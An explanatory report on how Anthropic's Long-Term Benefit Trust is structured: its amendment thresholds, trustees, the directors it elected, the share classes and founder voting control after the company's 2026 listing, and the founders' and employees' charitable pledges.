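Before November 2025, the right combination of stockholders could have approved a change with only 43 of the 100 votes, and no employees had to agree. The later rule requires 58 votes. If the seven founders held equal numbers of shares, the old rule would have required support from four of them. The new rule would require six, since five would hold only 71% of the group's shares.

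Outside investors could not do this alone. In the example, everyone other than the founders has 60 votes in total, which falls short of both 75 and 85. If the founders' share of the votes shrank to 15% or less, the others could reach 85% without them.

Series A investors also have more power than their 10 votes alone would give them. If they refuse to support a change, the three groups cannot agree, and the others need 85 of the remaining 90 votes. Tallinn and Moskovitz were Series A investors, so while the original investors kept their shares, people close to effective altruism could make it considerably harder to weaken the Trust.

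The rules therefore protect the Trust well against investors who want to abolish it over the founders' objections. They protect it much less when founders and investors agree, which is when outsiders might be needed most. If a rival were about to overtake Anthropic, the founders could easily come to share the investors' wish to release a model quickly. The trustees would then be the only group without a stake in the outcome, and the founders and investors might have the votes to change the trustees' powers.

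### The unpublished trust agreement

The requirement that 75% of the board approve an amendment also protects the trustees. On a five-person board, four directors have to agree, so two directors chosen by the Trust could block an amendment if both voted against it. The Trust gained the right to elect two directors in July 2024.

Stockholders might be able to change the trust agreement instead of amending the certificate, for example by altering how trustees are chosen or how they must use the Class T stock. Stein-Perlman thought most of the stockholders' power over the Trust probably came from that agreement. Loops similarly concluded, from the version of the certificate that Anthropic adopted in September 2026, that any override had to be outside the certificate. Nothing in that version let other stockholders override the Trust, and turning Class T stock into ordinary shares required the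 Trust's consent.

Morley and colleagues had written that the certificate, the trust agreement and the related contracts shared one set of amendment procedures. If so, the percentages in the table probably applied to the trust agreement too. But their description of the failsafe does not mention a board vote. If stockholders could change the trust agreement without a board vote, directors chosen by the Trust could not have blocked the change.

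Stein-Perlman's other worry was who could sue the trustees. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to enforce it, so someone else must be able to, and the agreement gives that right to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its shares for long enough. He first suspected that this was a way to control the trustees. Someone he consulted told him later that it was a normal feature of Delaware law and would matter only if the trustees broke the rules, though he had not verified this.

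That explanation is plausible, but the rule still favours stockholders over the public. Because the Trust's purpose includes stockholders' financial interests, they could sue trustees for caring too little about profit, while a member of the public who thought the trustees had ignored a dangerous model could not sue. Anthropic might sue them for neglecting its mission, but a company is unlikely to go to court to demand stricter supervision of itself.

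Stein-Perlman became less critical after studying the certificate. He found no major problems in it, though he warned that he was not a lawyer and might have missed some, and he tentatively concluded that the voting thresholds were reasonable. This weakens his argument from silence, because Anthropic had also kept quiet about those thresholds and they turned out better than he had feared. Companies also often keep contracts private out of habit or on legal advice.

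The two sides were also closer than the title of his first post suggests. He accepted that somebody might need to step in if the trustees did something illegitimate, and he did not claim that the Trust should have as much power as possible. Anthropic never claimed that the trustees were beyond challenge. A failsafe makes sense for a body that chooses its own members, particularly one that nobody had tried before. But people can't judge a failsafe if they don't know who can use it, and Anthropic was asking for credit for the Trust's independence while keeping the agreement private.

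The terms were still undisclosed on 22 October 2026, when Bilanz published the Journal's article. Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its prospectus four days later, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). It had announced the Trust about three years earlier.

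## The trustees and the directors they chose

Only one of the five trustees Anthropic chose in 2023 was still serving by October 2026. The two AI safety specialists had left by April 2024, and later trustees came from national security, law, economics and physics. The Trust was slow to elect directors to Anthropic's board, and it chose mainly current and former chief executives. Its directors held an actual majority for only 38 days before one of them resigned.

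### Who has served on the Trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists the first five trustees, and *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) gives the membership as of 21 October 2026. The ties to effective altruism in the table vary widely in strength, and some are only a grant to the trustee's employer.

| Trustee | Post when appointed | Closest known tie to effective altruism | Joined | Left, and reason given |
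|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Worked at GiveWell | 2023 | Still serving |
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a research institute | First director of the Georgetown centre that Open Philanthropy helped to start | 2023 | December 2023, to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | Advised Open Philanthropy | 2023 | April 2024, to lead AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute |
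| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a development charity | GiveWell has recommended her charity's work | 2023 | January 2026, end of term |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US | Later ran the Centre for Effective Altruism | 2023 | January 2026, end of term |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | Open Philanthropy has funded his think tank | 2025 | Still serving |
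| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Head of the Carnegie Endowment | Ran the think tank where Holden Karnofsky once worked | January 2026 | August 2026, to become an Anthropic executive |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist, former chair of the Federal Reserve | None known | July 2026 | Still serving |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | None known | October 2026 | Still serving |

Robinson had the strongest tie to the movement, because he ran its central organisation while he was a trustee. Bahl's tie is little evidence of her views on AI, since a charity can impress GiveWell without having a position on AI.

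The Trust has five seats but has been short of members since December 2023. After Christiano left, it had only three members for at least the rest of 2024. It had three again for most of the first half of 2026 and from August to October that year. Investors apparently had not reduced the number of seats, because Kahn counted two open ones before Stubbs took one of them. A commenter on AI Lab Watch's post wondered in mid-2026 whether investors had quietly done so.

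Anthropic (2026) announced that Bahl and Robinson had "concluded their terms" but did not explain why they had not stayed on. Trustees serve one-year terms, so their colleagues must have re-elected both of them at least once. Both praised Anthropic's leaders as they left, and neither hinted at a dispute.

Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had been a trustee for less than seven months when Anthropic hired him as its first chief global affairs officer, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. He left the Trust to take the job and now reports to Daniela Amodei. There is no evidence that he was lenient with the company while he was a trustee. But trustees hold no shares so that they will have no financial reason to please Anthropic, and the prospect of a senior job there gives them one. A waiting period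 before trustees could join the company would reduce this problem.

### Why the membership changed

Anthropic says AI now affects so much of society that the Trust needs a wider range of expertise. It presented Fontaine as someone who understood how powerful AI would affect national security, and Bernanke as someone who had studied how economies react to sudden change. The Next Web's *Anthropic puts the man who steered the Fed through 2008* (2026) notes that regulators were worried about what Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model for cyberattacks, could do to banks. Bernanke's experience as a central banker makes him a sensible person to consult about that risk.

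Some of the newer trustees also know more about catastrophic risk than their job titles suggest. Cuéllar co-led a 2025 study that informed SB 53, a California law that protects whistleblowers at AI companies and makes large developers report safety incidents. Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for one of the most pessimistic views in AI safety, that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone.

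Political caution is another possible explanation. In 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military uses, and the Trump administration temporarily stopped the company from selling its two most advanced models to foreigners. Defense Department accounts had attacked effective altruism by name. Anthropic's opponents could easily have attacked the company for keeping the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism as a trustee. But Cuéllar had worked in Barack Obama's White House, which made him an odd choice for anyone trying mainly to please a Republican administration.

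The least flattering explanation is that the trustees lost interest in the danger the Trust was created to guard against. The first departures are weak evidence for this, because Matheny and Christiano left for reasons unrelated to the Trust's direction. The later appointments are better evidence, because none of the four new trustees had made a career in AI safety, even though there has been room for a specialist since December 2023. A wish for wider expertise explains why the trustees wanted an economist, but not why they left a seat empty instead of giving it to someone like Christiano.

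They may have had trouble finding one. Many of the best-known researchers work for Anthropic or a rival, own shares in one of these companies, or have joined a government body, as Christiano did. Most of the others are close to the effective altruism community, so political caution would have ruled out many of them.

Anthropic's descriptions of the Trust do not quite match. In July 2026 it summed up the trustees' experience as "global health, national security, law, policy, and economics", which leaves out AI safety. Its prospectus three months later listed AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the Trust's members were intended to have. This supports thezvi's view of the Trust as a body for good governance in general. Trustees can ask searching questions about AI safety without having worked on it, but it helps if at least one of them knows the field well enough to recognize wrong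 answers.

### The directors and who elected them

The director closest to effective altruism was Luke Muehlhauser, Jaan Tallinn's choice for the board. In May 2024, Anthropic announced in *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* that the Trust had appointed Kreps as its first director, and said Muehlhauser was leaving the board to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy.

AI Lab Watch's Zach Stein-Perlman had no suspicions about the departure but wished another safety-focused person had taken the seat. He had a "weak impression" that Open Philanthropy could have filled it until the Trust was due to do so, and thought giving it up was probably a mistake. When he learned that the Trust would gain its second seat that July, he understood why nobody had bothered with a replacement, who might have served for only two months.

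The table shows everyone known to have sat on the board since the Trust elected its first director, plus Muehlhauser. The Trust's seats aren't publicly numbered, so the table matches them to directors in the order they joined.

| Director | Main role | Elected by | Trust gained the seat | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic's chief executive | Common stockholders | – | Before 2024 | – |
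| Daniela Amodei | Anthropic's president | Common stockholders (disputed) | – | Before 2024 | – |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Open Philanthropy | Stockholders | – | After the 2021 funding round | May 2024 |
| Yasmin Razavi | Spark Capital, an investor | Preferred stockholders | – | 2023 | – |
| Jay Kreps | Head of Confluent, a data company | The Trust | September 2023 (planned) | May 2024 | May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder and former head of Netflix | The Trust | July 2024 | 2025 | – |
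| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, and Trump White House official | Probably the Trust | November 2024 | February 2026 | – |
| Vas Narasimhan | Head of Novartis, a drug company | The Trust | Not public | April 2026 | – |

Anthropic (2026) did not disclose who had elected Liddell. Loops inferred that the Trust had, assuming that common stockholders had elected both Amodeis. Stein-Perlman thought it more likely that the Trust controlled Daniela Amodei's seat and that Anthropic was counting her as one of the Trust's directors. He believed that her seat had passed to the Trust in November 2024 and that the trustees had never replaced her, though he admitted that he could not recall a clean source.

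If Stein-Perlman is right, the Trust's claim to a majority depended on counting a co-founder of Anthropic who is also the company's president and the chief executive's sister, whereas if loops is right, the Trust had four directors from outside the company. The count is the same either way, but the difference matters a lot to anyone who sees the Trust as a check on the founders.

### Why the Trust took so long

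The Trust elected its first director about eight months later than planned. It took at least five months to fill the second seat and, if Liddell's seat was the third, about 15 months to fill that one. It gained the power to elect a majority of the board in November 2024, but the directors it elected did not form a majority until 14 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment.

The majority lasted until 22 May, when Kreps left. Loops presumed that he had a conflict of interest. His seat was still empty on 7 October, which left the board with three directors chosen by the Trust and three elected by stockholders. The chief executive normally breaks a tie, so Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote if the two groups had disagreed. During those months Anthropic rewrote its certificate of incorporation and prepared to sell shares to the public. By not filling the seat, the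 trustees gave up their best chance of influencing how the company would be run after the listing.

Critics have been suspicious of the delays since 2024. The Trust made its first appointment soon after Stein-Perlman publicly asked whether it had elected anyone. One commenter was about 75% confident that Anthropic had timed its announcement of Kreps to limit bad publicity, although the appointment had probably been under way for some time. Stein-Perlman thought the timing was more likely a coincidence or the result of questions from staff. The same commenter pointed out that Anthropic had promised a fifth director, yet the board still had four members because Muehlhauser left as Kreps arrived.

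Anthropic did not explain the delays when it announced its new directors. In fairness, it promised in 2023 to deliver a majority within four years and did so in less than three. Its wish to correct mistakes along the way is a good reason to delay giving the trustees a seat, but a poor reason for the trustees to leave a seat empty once they have it, because they can't learn how well a director performs until they appoint one.

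A more sympathetic explanation is that there were few trustees, they had demanding jobs elsewhere, and they needed directors whom a fast-growing company would respect. They may also have been reluctant to replace Daniela Amodei. Anthropic eventually enlarged the board to seven, which let the Trust add directors without removing a founder.

### What the trustees do besides electing directors

Most of what outsiders know about the trustees' other work comes from Anthropic's promises to consult them. An early version of its Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to share the results of its safety evaluations promptly with the board and the Trust. The employee responsible for the policy also had to report to both every quarter on how well Anthropic was following it and point out any failures. If Anthropic kept these promises, the trustees have had regular information about its most dangerous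 models, which they would need to judge the directors.

The trustees also advise the board and management on major decisions about AI's risks and effects on society. Anthropic said that Bernanke would contribute to its economic research. That work is closer to consulting than to oversight, and a trustee who helps with Anthropic's research may find it harder to criticise the company.

Anthropic's announcements about the Trust do not mention the trustees removing a director, objecting to a model's release or changing a company decision. The trustees may have done some of these things privately, since Anthropic might act on a private objection from people who can replace its directors. Anthropic does not publish the trustees' advice or its replies, so outsiders cannot tell whether the trustees have influenced decisions privately or have never objected.

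The trustees may also not be entirely free to choose directors. Loops noticed that the September 2026 certificate seemed to make the Trust a party to a separate voting agreement with other stockholders. The agreement was not public at the time, and loops thought it might require the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Companies often use such agreements for routine purposes, so the apparent existence of one is a reason to ask for the document rather than evidence that anyone controls the trustees' votes.

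Trustees could also influence Anthropic by threatening to resign in public. The Next Web reported supporters' argument that having a trustee as prominent as Bernanke makes it riskier for Anthropic to ignore the Trust. Investors would notice if a former chair of the Federal Reserve resigned in protest, though so far no trustee has left in public protest.

### Whether the directors know enough about catastrophic risk

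None of the directors Anthropic has publicly credited to the Trust had worked on catastrophic AI risks before joining the board, and neither had Liddell. One critic looked for signs that Hastings cared much about such risks and found none. Anthropic gave largely commercial reasons for choosing Kreps, such as his experience building a technology company and serving business customers.

Anthropic made a broader case for Hastings, citing his service on the boards of Facebook, Microsoft and Bloomberg, his donations of hundreds of millions of dollars to charter schools, and his $50 million gift to Bowdoin College for research on AI and humanity. The research covers work, education, relationships and ethical rules for using AI. These subjects are worthwhile, but research on them need not address whether a company can control a system smarter than its staff.

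Narasimhan's experience with drug regulation is relevant to an AI company's board. He has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, and Novartis cannot sell a medicine until it has convinced regulators that the drug is safe enough. No AI company faces such a strict test before releasing a model. Because he is used to delaying valuable products until the evidence is ready, he may be less persuaded than a software executive by the argument that a rival is about to launch.

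The general case for appointing experienced executives is that a director's main job is to judge the people running the company. Someone who has run a large organisation knows how managers hide bad news, how to question a chief executive and how to plan for a successor. Ilya Sutskever has said that inexperience hurt OpenAI's directors when they dismissed Sam Altman. Hastings would probably have called the largest investors before dismissing him.

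Ordinary stockholders would also have been happy to elect Hastings or Kreps, which weakens this case. If the trustees choose the same sort of director as investors would, they add independence only in that a different group can remove that director. This could still matter in a crisis, but only if the trustees recognised the crisis and acted on it.

Directors can also hire advisers and question Anthropic's many safety researchers. But those researchers work for Dario Amodei, who is also the director who knows the most about AI. KSL reported that Anthropic described in its prospectus a board committee on safety and risk, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell. Both have managed serious risks in other fields, but neither they nor the trustees who oversee the board have spent a career studying how AI models fail. If Anthropic's staff told the committee that a new model was safe to release, its members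 would have to rely on outside experts to check.

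## Who controls Anthropic since its stock market listing

Anthropic's founders now control just over half the votes on most stockholder matters, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust fills most of the board seats. Neither can replace a majority of the directors without the other's cooperation. A standoff would leave the current managers in charge, which favours the founders because they run the company.

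### The listing

On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It filed the prospectus publicly on 26 October. On 18 November it priced its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had first planned, and trading began the next day. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) reported that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion.

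That valuation includes shares that Anthropic may still have to issue. Existing shares alone were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, based on the figures in NDTV's *Anthropic IPO Raises $81.3 Billion. Stock Soars, Then Slips. What Comes Next?*

Nearly all of the money went to Anthropic. Existing shareholders received $1.96 billion, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic closes its first session at $97.17*. All of that went to the seven founders, who each sold 3,378,378 shares for about $280 million and kept more than 98% of their holdings. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of non-voting shares privately to seven companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft.

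### The five classes of shares

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, which separate voting power from ownership. The table below draws on Financial Express and NDTV Profit. In it, "general matters" are those on which stockholders vote together, such as the election of directors to seats other than the Trust's.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
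| F (one share) | Founder LLC, the founders' company | 50.1% on general matters, none on the Trust's directors | None |
| T (one share) | The Trust | Elects and removes the Trust's directors, none on general matters | None |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

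Shares sold on Nasdaq are Class A stock, which gives its owners a normal claim on Anthropic's profits but a weak vote. The founders' percentages imply that about 7.5 billion Class A shares existed after the listing. Buyers paid $81.3 billion for the 980 million shares in the offering, which were about 13% of the class and carried around 6.5% of the votes on general matters. Four of the founders have about as many votes through their own Class A shares.

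Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when the holder transfers them to an unrelated buyer. So although Amazon can't vote with its stake in Anthropic, an unrelated buyer of that stake could.

### How the founders vote together

The members of Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann is not a member. Many accounts call him a founder, but Anthropic describes him in its prospectus only as "often referred to as a co-founder", according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. The group with the most votes thus excludes one of the company's most open adherents of effective altruism, though nothing suggests that this is why he is not a member.

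Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, regardless of how much stock they own. Any four of the seven can normally direct all 50.1% of the votes it carries, though some decisions need a larger majority. Dario Amodei cannot direct them alone, unlike Mark Zuckerberg, who personally controls more than half of the votes at Meta.

The founders can also vote their own Class A shares as they please. Financial Express puts these at 1.6% of the total votes for each founder. If all seven cast all their votes the same way, they would have about 61% of the total (50.1% + 7 × 1.6%).

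The founders together own about 10% of Anthropic, or a little under 1.5% each, after successive funding rounds diluted their stakes. Weinberg and Pau (2026) reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that Anthropic wanted to protect them from pressure by outside shareholders by giving them extra votes, which they had never had before.

Dilution will not weaken the Class F share, because its number of votes changes with the number of Class A shares. To keep 50.1% of the total, it must carry 50.1 ÷ 49.9, or about 1.004, votes for every Class A vote. With 7.5 billion Class A shares, that comes to about 7.53 billion votes.

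If Amazon sold its entire stake, which Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* puts at nearly 15% of existing shares, roughly 2 billion shares would become Class A. Every other Class A share, including the founders', would lose about a fifth of its voting weight, but the Class F share would gain about 2 billion votes and still have 50.1%. Jaan Tallinn and FTX had no such protection when new investors diluted their stakes.

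### When founders disagree or leave

If all seven founders vote, one side must have at least four votes, but a tie could happen if a founder abstained or left. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the Class F votes would then generally follow the Class A holders' votes, if enough of those holders voted.

For example, suppose six founders remain and split three to three over a proposal. If 60% of the Class A votes are in favour, then 60% of the Class F votes also go in favour, and the proposal passes with 60% overall. The other investors would in effect decide the matter. This gives the founders a strong reason to settle their disagreements before a vote.

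A founder can lose their place in Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The remaining members keep the full 50.1%, so the power the founders now share would be concentrated in fewer people as members left. If only five were left, three could direct the votes, and if three were left, two could.

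The Class F share starts to expire once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. After a 450-day transition, Anthropic takes the share back without payment. The founders' voting control would therefore last about a year and a half after their number fell below three. The Straits Times reported that successors also count towards the minimum, so control might last longer if founders can pass on their places.

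Once the Class F share is gone, Class A holders will decide general matters, and directors will serve staggered three-year terms in three groups. Most large American companies have moved away from such terms, as KSL points out, because annual elections make directors more responsive to stockholders. Staggered terms slow a hostile takeover because a buyer cannot replace the whole board at one meeting. The Trust will keep its seats if it still holds the Class T share.

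### Who fills the seven board seats

Reuters reported from a September draft of the prospectus that the Trust would elect four directors and the other stockholders three. But the Associated Press, in an article on Boston 25 News, reported from the later filing that each group would elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh director, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

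The two accounts are consistent if the seventh director holds one of the Trust's four seats. Anthropic says in its prospectus that the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Trust's directors, who will make up a majority of the board. A majority of seven is at least four, so the Trust must have another director besides the three it elects freely, and the word "generally" allows for an exception. On this reading, the Trust has four seats but can fill only three of them alone. Either Reuters left out the consent rule or Anthropic added it after September.

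| Seats | Who chooses the director | Can the Trust replace the director alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The Trust | Yes |
| 1 | The Trust, with the nominating committee's consent | No |
| 3 | Class A and Class F stockholders | No |

Founder LLC has more than half of the votes, so it can decide the three stockholder elections. Anthropic told investors that Class A buyers could not change the outcome of a director's election "regardless of how they vote".

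The September draft placed both Amodeis in stockholder seats, along with a third director whom Anthropic had not yet named. It had been unclear whether Anthropic counted Daniela Amodei as one of the Trust's directors, but the draft shows that it does not, at least after the listing. The Trust's three directors would then be Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. A fourth Trust seat, which Jay Kreps left in May, was still empty in early October. If that is the seat that needs the committee's consent, the Trust cannot regain an actual majority without the founders' approval.

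### If the trustees thought a model was unsafe

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model that the trustees consider dangerous, and all seven directors support the release. To have the board delay it, the trustees need four directors who will vote for a delay.

The trustees can freely replace three of the four Trust directors with people who share their concern, but the board would still favour the release by four votes to three. To change that result, they would also have to replace the fourth Trust director, and the nominating committee would have to approve both the removal and the replacement. A committee led by people who wanted the release could refuse either. The trustees cannot choose who fills the other three seats because Founder LLC does.

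If the committee refused, the three new directors would have to persuade one of the remaining four. They might succeed, because the seventh director would be someone the Trust had once nominated, and a founder could also have doubts about a model. But the trustees could not compel any of the four to agree.

If the seventh seat were empty, the new directors could bring the board to a three-three tie. Motions to stop the release or to dismiss Dario Amodei would normally fail on a tie, so management could carry on unless the matter needed the board's approval. An empty seat would therefore help the trustees block new decisions more than it would help them stop something already under way.

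Finding three new directors during a dispute would also take time, and Anthropic could release the model first. Weinberg and Pau reported that trustees often attend board meetings and advise on safety, so they would probably hear of a contested model early enough to object before resorting to new directors.

Replacing three directors at once would hurt Anthropic even if it changed no vote, because customers, regulators and employees would want to know why the Trust had done it. The threat of that publicity may give the trustees more influence than the three directors' votes, but they can use it only if they are prepared to damage a company they are meant to help succeed.

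Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, similarly told the Associated Press that trustees who disagreed with management would have to go through the effort of removing directors, and "may not be able to remove a majority".

### An exemption that rests on the Trust's control

Nasdaq normally requires independent directors, who have no management role or similar tie to the company, to choose board candidates. It exempts a "controlled company", in which one shareholder or group has most of the voting power in director elections. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic qualifies because the Trust may elect a majority of the board.

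Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating and corporate governance committee, but it does not use all the flexibility the rules allow. Its audit and compensation committees consist only of independent directors, and it says that most of the board is independent too.

But the one exemption Anthropic does use affects the Trust directly. It lets Anthropic bypass a normal safeguard and put a founder on the nominating committee, because the Trust is supposed to control a majority of the board seats. That committee can stop the Trust from filling the seat that gives it the majority, so the Trust might not be able to win a vote in a dispute with the founders.

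The trustees might try to change the committee. Boards usually choose their own committees, so four directors acting together could normally appoint new members. But the Trust would need the fourth director's vote, which it was already missing.

A reasonable argument for the consent rule is that the trustees choose their own successors and own no shares, so without the rule three of the five might be able to hand the board to people nobody else trusted. But an independent committee could have provided the same protection without giving the founders a say over the people who supervise them.

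### Changing the Trust or losing its share

Before the listing, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, as Morley and colleagues explained. Coverage of the new structure is clearer about the board than about whether stockholders still have this power. Libnanews mentions only that the Class T share has different conditions for amendment from Class F.

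The old formula has probably changed. It gave separate votes to the holders of Series A shares and of other preferred stock, and companies usually convert preferred stock into common stock when they list. If Anthropic did so, Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and the other early investors have lost the separate votes that made it harder to weaken the Trust without them.

Outside investors would still have trouble overriding the Trust if the last known threshold, 85% of the votes, remains in force. Whether the Class F share counts towards that total makes a difference:

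- If it counts, everyone except the founders has about 39% of the votes, which is far too little. The founders have 61% and would need another 24 points from the others.
- If it does not count, the founders have about 22% of the Class A votes and everyone else has 78%. That would have been enough under the 75% threshold that applied before November 2025, but it falls short of 85%.

In both cases the investors would need support from some of the founders. On these numbers, Wall Street could not veto Anthropic's mission alone, although the headline of a June 2026 article by Gioino described the mission as one it could veto. The greater danger to the Trust is still an agreement between the founders and the investors, and the listing has given the founders more power in such an agreement.

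The old rules also required three quarters of the directors to support a change to the certificate of incorporation. On a board of seven, that is six directors, so any two of the Trust's directors could block a change. If Anthropic kept this rule, the three seats that the Trust controls freely are enough to prevent the Trust's formal abolition, but not to stop a model.

Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share leaving the Trust. It says this planning will "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The trustees cannot sell the share. KSL reported that if someone not bound by Anthropic's mission acquired it anyway, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

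This would be a weak substitute for the Trust, because the duty to consider that purpose is hard to enforce. A new holder of the Class T share could choose directors who did the minimum to meet that duty, and those directors would probably be within the law.

### Does founder control protect the mission?

Anthropic defends the structure by arguing that markets punish caution. It warned investors that it might make decisions that conflict with their short-, medium- or long-term financial interests. As examples of restraint, it cited its limited release of Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and its choice not to build image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. Stockholders who wanted faster growth could try to elect directors who would reverse such choices, but the founders can use the Class F share to defeat them.

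A takeover bid shows the pressure more clearly. Gadinis said Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Elon Musk's bid, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run the company, because he offered so much more than their advisers said it was worth. Anthropic's directors, by contrast, could weigh its mission against a high bid, and the founders could vote a merger down.

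Anthropic made the choices given as examples of restraint before its founders had extra votes, so those choices do not show that the founders needed them. Its earlier investors had accepted an unusual company and apparently let the founders run it. The extra votes are a precaution against public stockholders, who have not caused trouble so far but may be less patient, since many will own the stock through index funds or will have bought it for a quick gain.

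It also assumes that pressure from investors always works against safety, but activist shareholders at Meta pressed for children's safety at its annual meetings. Meta resisted for years, and the shareholders could not win a vote that Zuckerberg opposed. In August 2026, it agreed to pay up to $18 billion over concerns about children's safety. If Anthropic's investors one day asked for stricter testing or a slower release, four founders could defeat them just as easily.

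Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that Silicon Valley has "echo chambers" whose members sincerely believe that what they do is good for humanity, and that someone inside one might not ask the right questions about how to measure a public benefit. Her criticism applies especially well to Founder LLC, whose seven members left OpenAI together, have worked together for years and include a brother and sister. Their unity makes the company stable but also makes it less likely that any four of them will see a mistake the others have missed.

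The Trust should correct for this, since its members come from outside. But it has the fewest guaranteed seats when the founders agree with one another and are wrong.

Kreps also expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. She pointed to open-source Chinese models that may answer dangerous questions that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models refuse. If customers moved to those models, American companies might loosen their restrictions to win them back. Votes cannot protect Anthropic from this competition, and the founders would have to decide whether to loosen restrictions even if their investors were patient.

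The founders also have money at stake. At the offer price, each still held shares worth about $20 billion, although all seven have promised to give most of their equity away. The trustees receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year but no shares, which separates their oversight from the company's profits. That separation does not extend to the directors they elect, who own stock. At $83 a share, Narasimhan's holding was worth about $14.6 million, and Hastings and Liddell had about $780,000 each, though these sums are small for such wealthy people.

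Listing may help outsiders learn more about Anthropic. Gadinis expects investors to ask the company many more questions now that it is public, and the company to answer partly because it wants their trust. He thought this incentive to be open could matter as much as the formal structure. Anthropic published the trust agreement only when it filed to sell shares, which supports his point. But investors will mostly ask about risks to their money, so they might ask fewer questions about a dangerous model that sold well than about a safe one that sold badly.

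A falling share price could also put pressure on the company without a shareholder vote. Truist, a financial company, studied 32 of the largest stock market listings and found that more than half of the stocks fell by at least 50% at some point in their first year. Such a fall would immediately hurt employees paid partly in stock, and employees did the most to defeat OpenAI's board in 2023. Anthropic would also have to sell more shares to raise the same amount of money.

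## Pledges to give the money away

Anthropic's founders, its employees and the company itself have pledged about $250 billion in stock to charity or public benefit, at the listing price of $83 a share. They seem to have transferred only a few billion dollars' worth so far. Most of the pledges are not legally enforceable, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

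News reports often add the promises together, but different people made them on different terms:

| Promise | Who made it | What it covers | Value at $83 a share | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% pledge | Individuals, including at least 50 current and former staff | At least a tenth of lifetime income | Unknown | Nobody |
| 80% pledge | The seven co-founders | 80% of their equity in Anthropic | $113 billion | Nobody |
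| Donation match | Anthropic | One or three shares for each share an employee gives | About $46 billion | Probably employees who have given |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic | About 5% of the company's shares | About $71 billion | Nobody outside the company |

Anthropic puts the total at roughly 20% of its shares, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. The published figures add up to 3.0 billion shares out of about 17 billion, or 18%. The founders' 80% comes to 1.36 billion shares. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives nearly 850 million shares for the Fund and more than 550 million for the match. It also puts employees' own pledges at about $23 billion, or some 240 million shares at the $95 price it used.

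### The 10% pledge

Giving What We Can started with 23 signatories. It had more than 7,000 by early 2022, according to the University of Oxford (2022), and now has almost 11,500. They have given more than $500 million in total, according to Takvim's *Anthropic kurucuları hisselerinin yüzde 80'ini ayırdı*. The 80% pledge by Anthropic's founders is worth more than 200 times that amount.

The Wall Street Journal found at least 50 current and former Anthropic employees among the signatories, according to Infobae, and the Financial Times counted more than 60. Three are co-founders: Dario Amodei, who was the 43rd person to sign, in 2010; Tom Brown, who is responsible for computing infrastructure; and Jack Clark, who heads the Anthropic Institute. Takvim also names the safety researcher Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon, who has since left the company and warned that superintelligence could escape human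 control. Transformer wrote in March 2026 that dozens of other employees had almost certainly signed, "if not hundreds", and the two newspapers' counts support the lower figure.

The 10% pledge is a poor fit for people whose wealth is mostly in shares, because it is based on income. Giving What We Can acknowledged this in *Head of TED Chris Anderson Signs New “Wealth Pledge”* (2024), when it added an option to give at least 2.5% of one's wealth each year. A founder with a salary of $1 million and $20 billion in shares would give $100,000 a year under the 10% pledge until they sold some of the shares, while 2.5% of their wealth would be about $500 million a year.

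A founder who sells shares at a profit would presumably count the profit as income. If so, the three signatories would each owe about $28 million, because each founder sold about $280 million of stock in the listing and almost all of it was profit.

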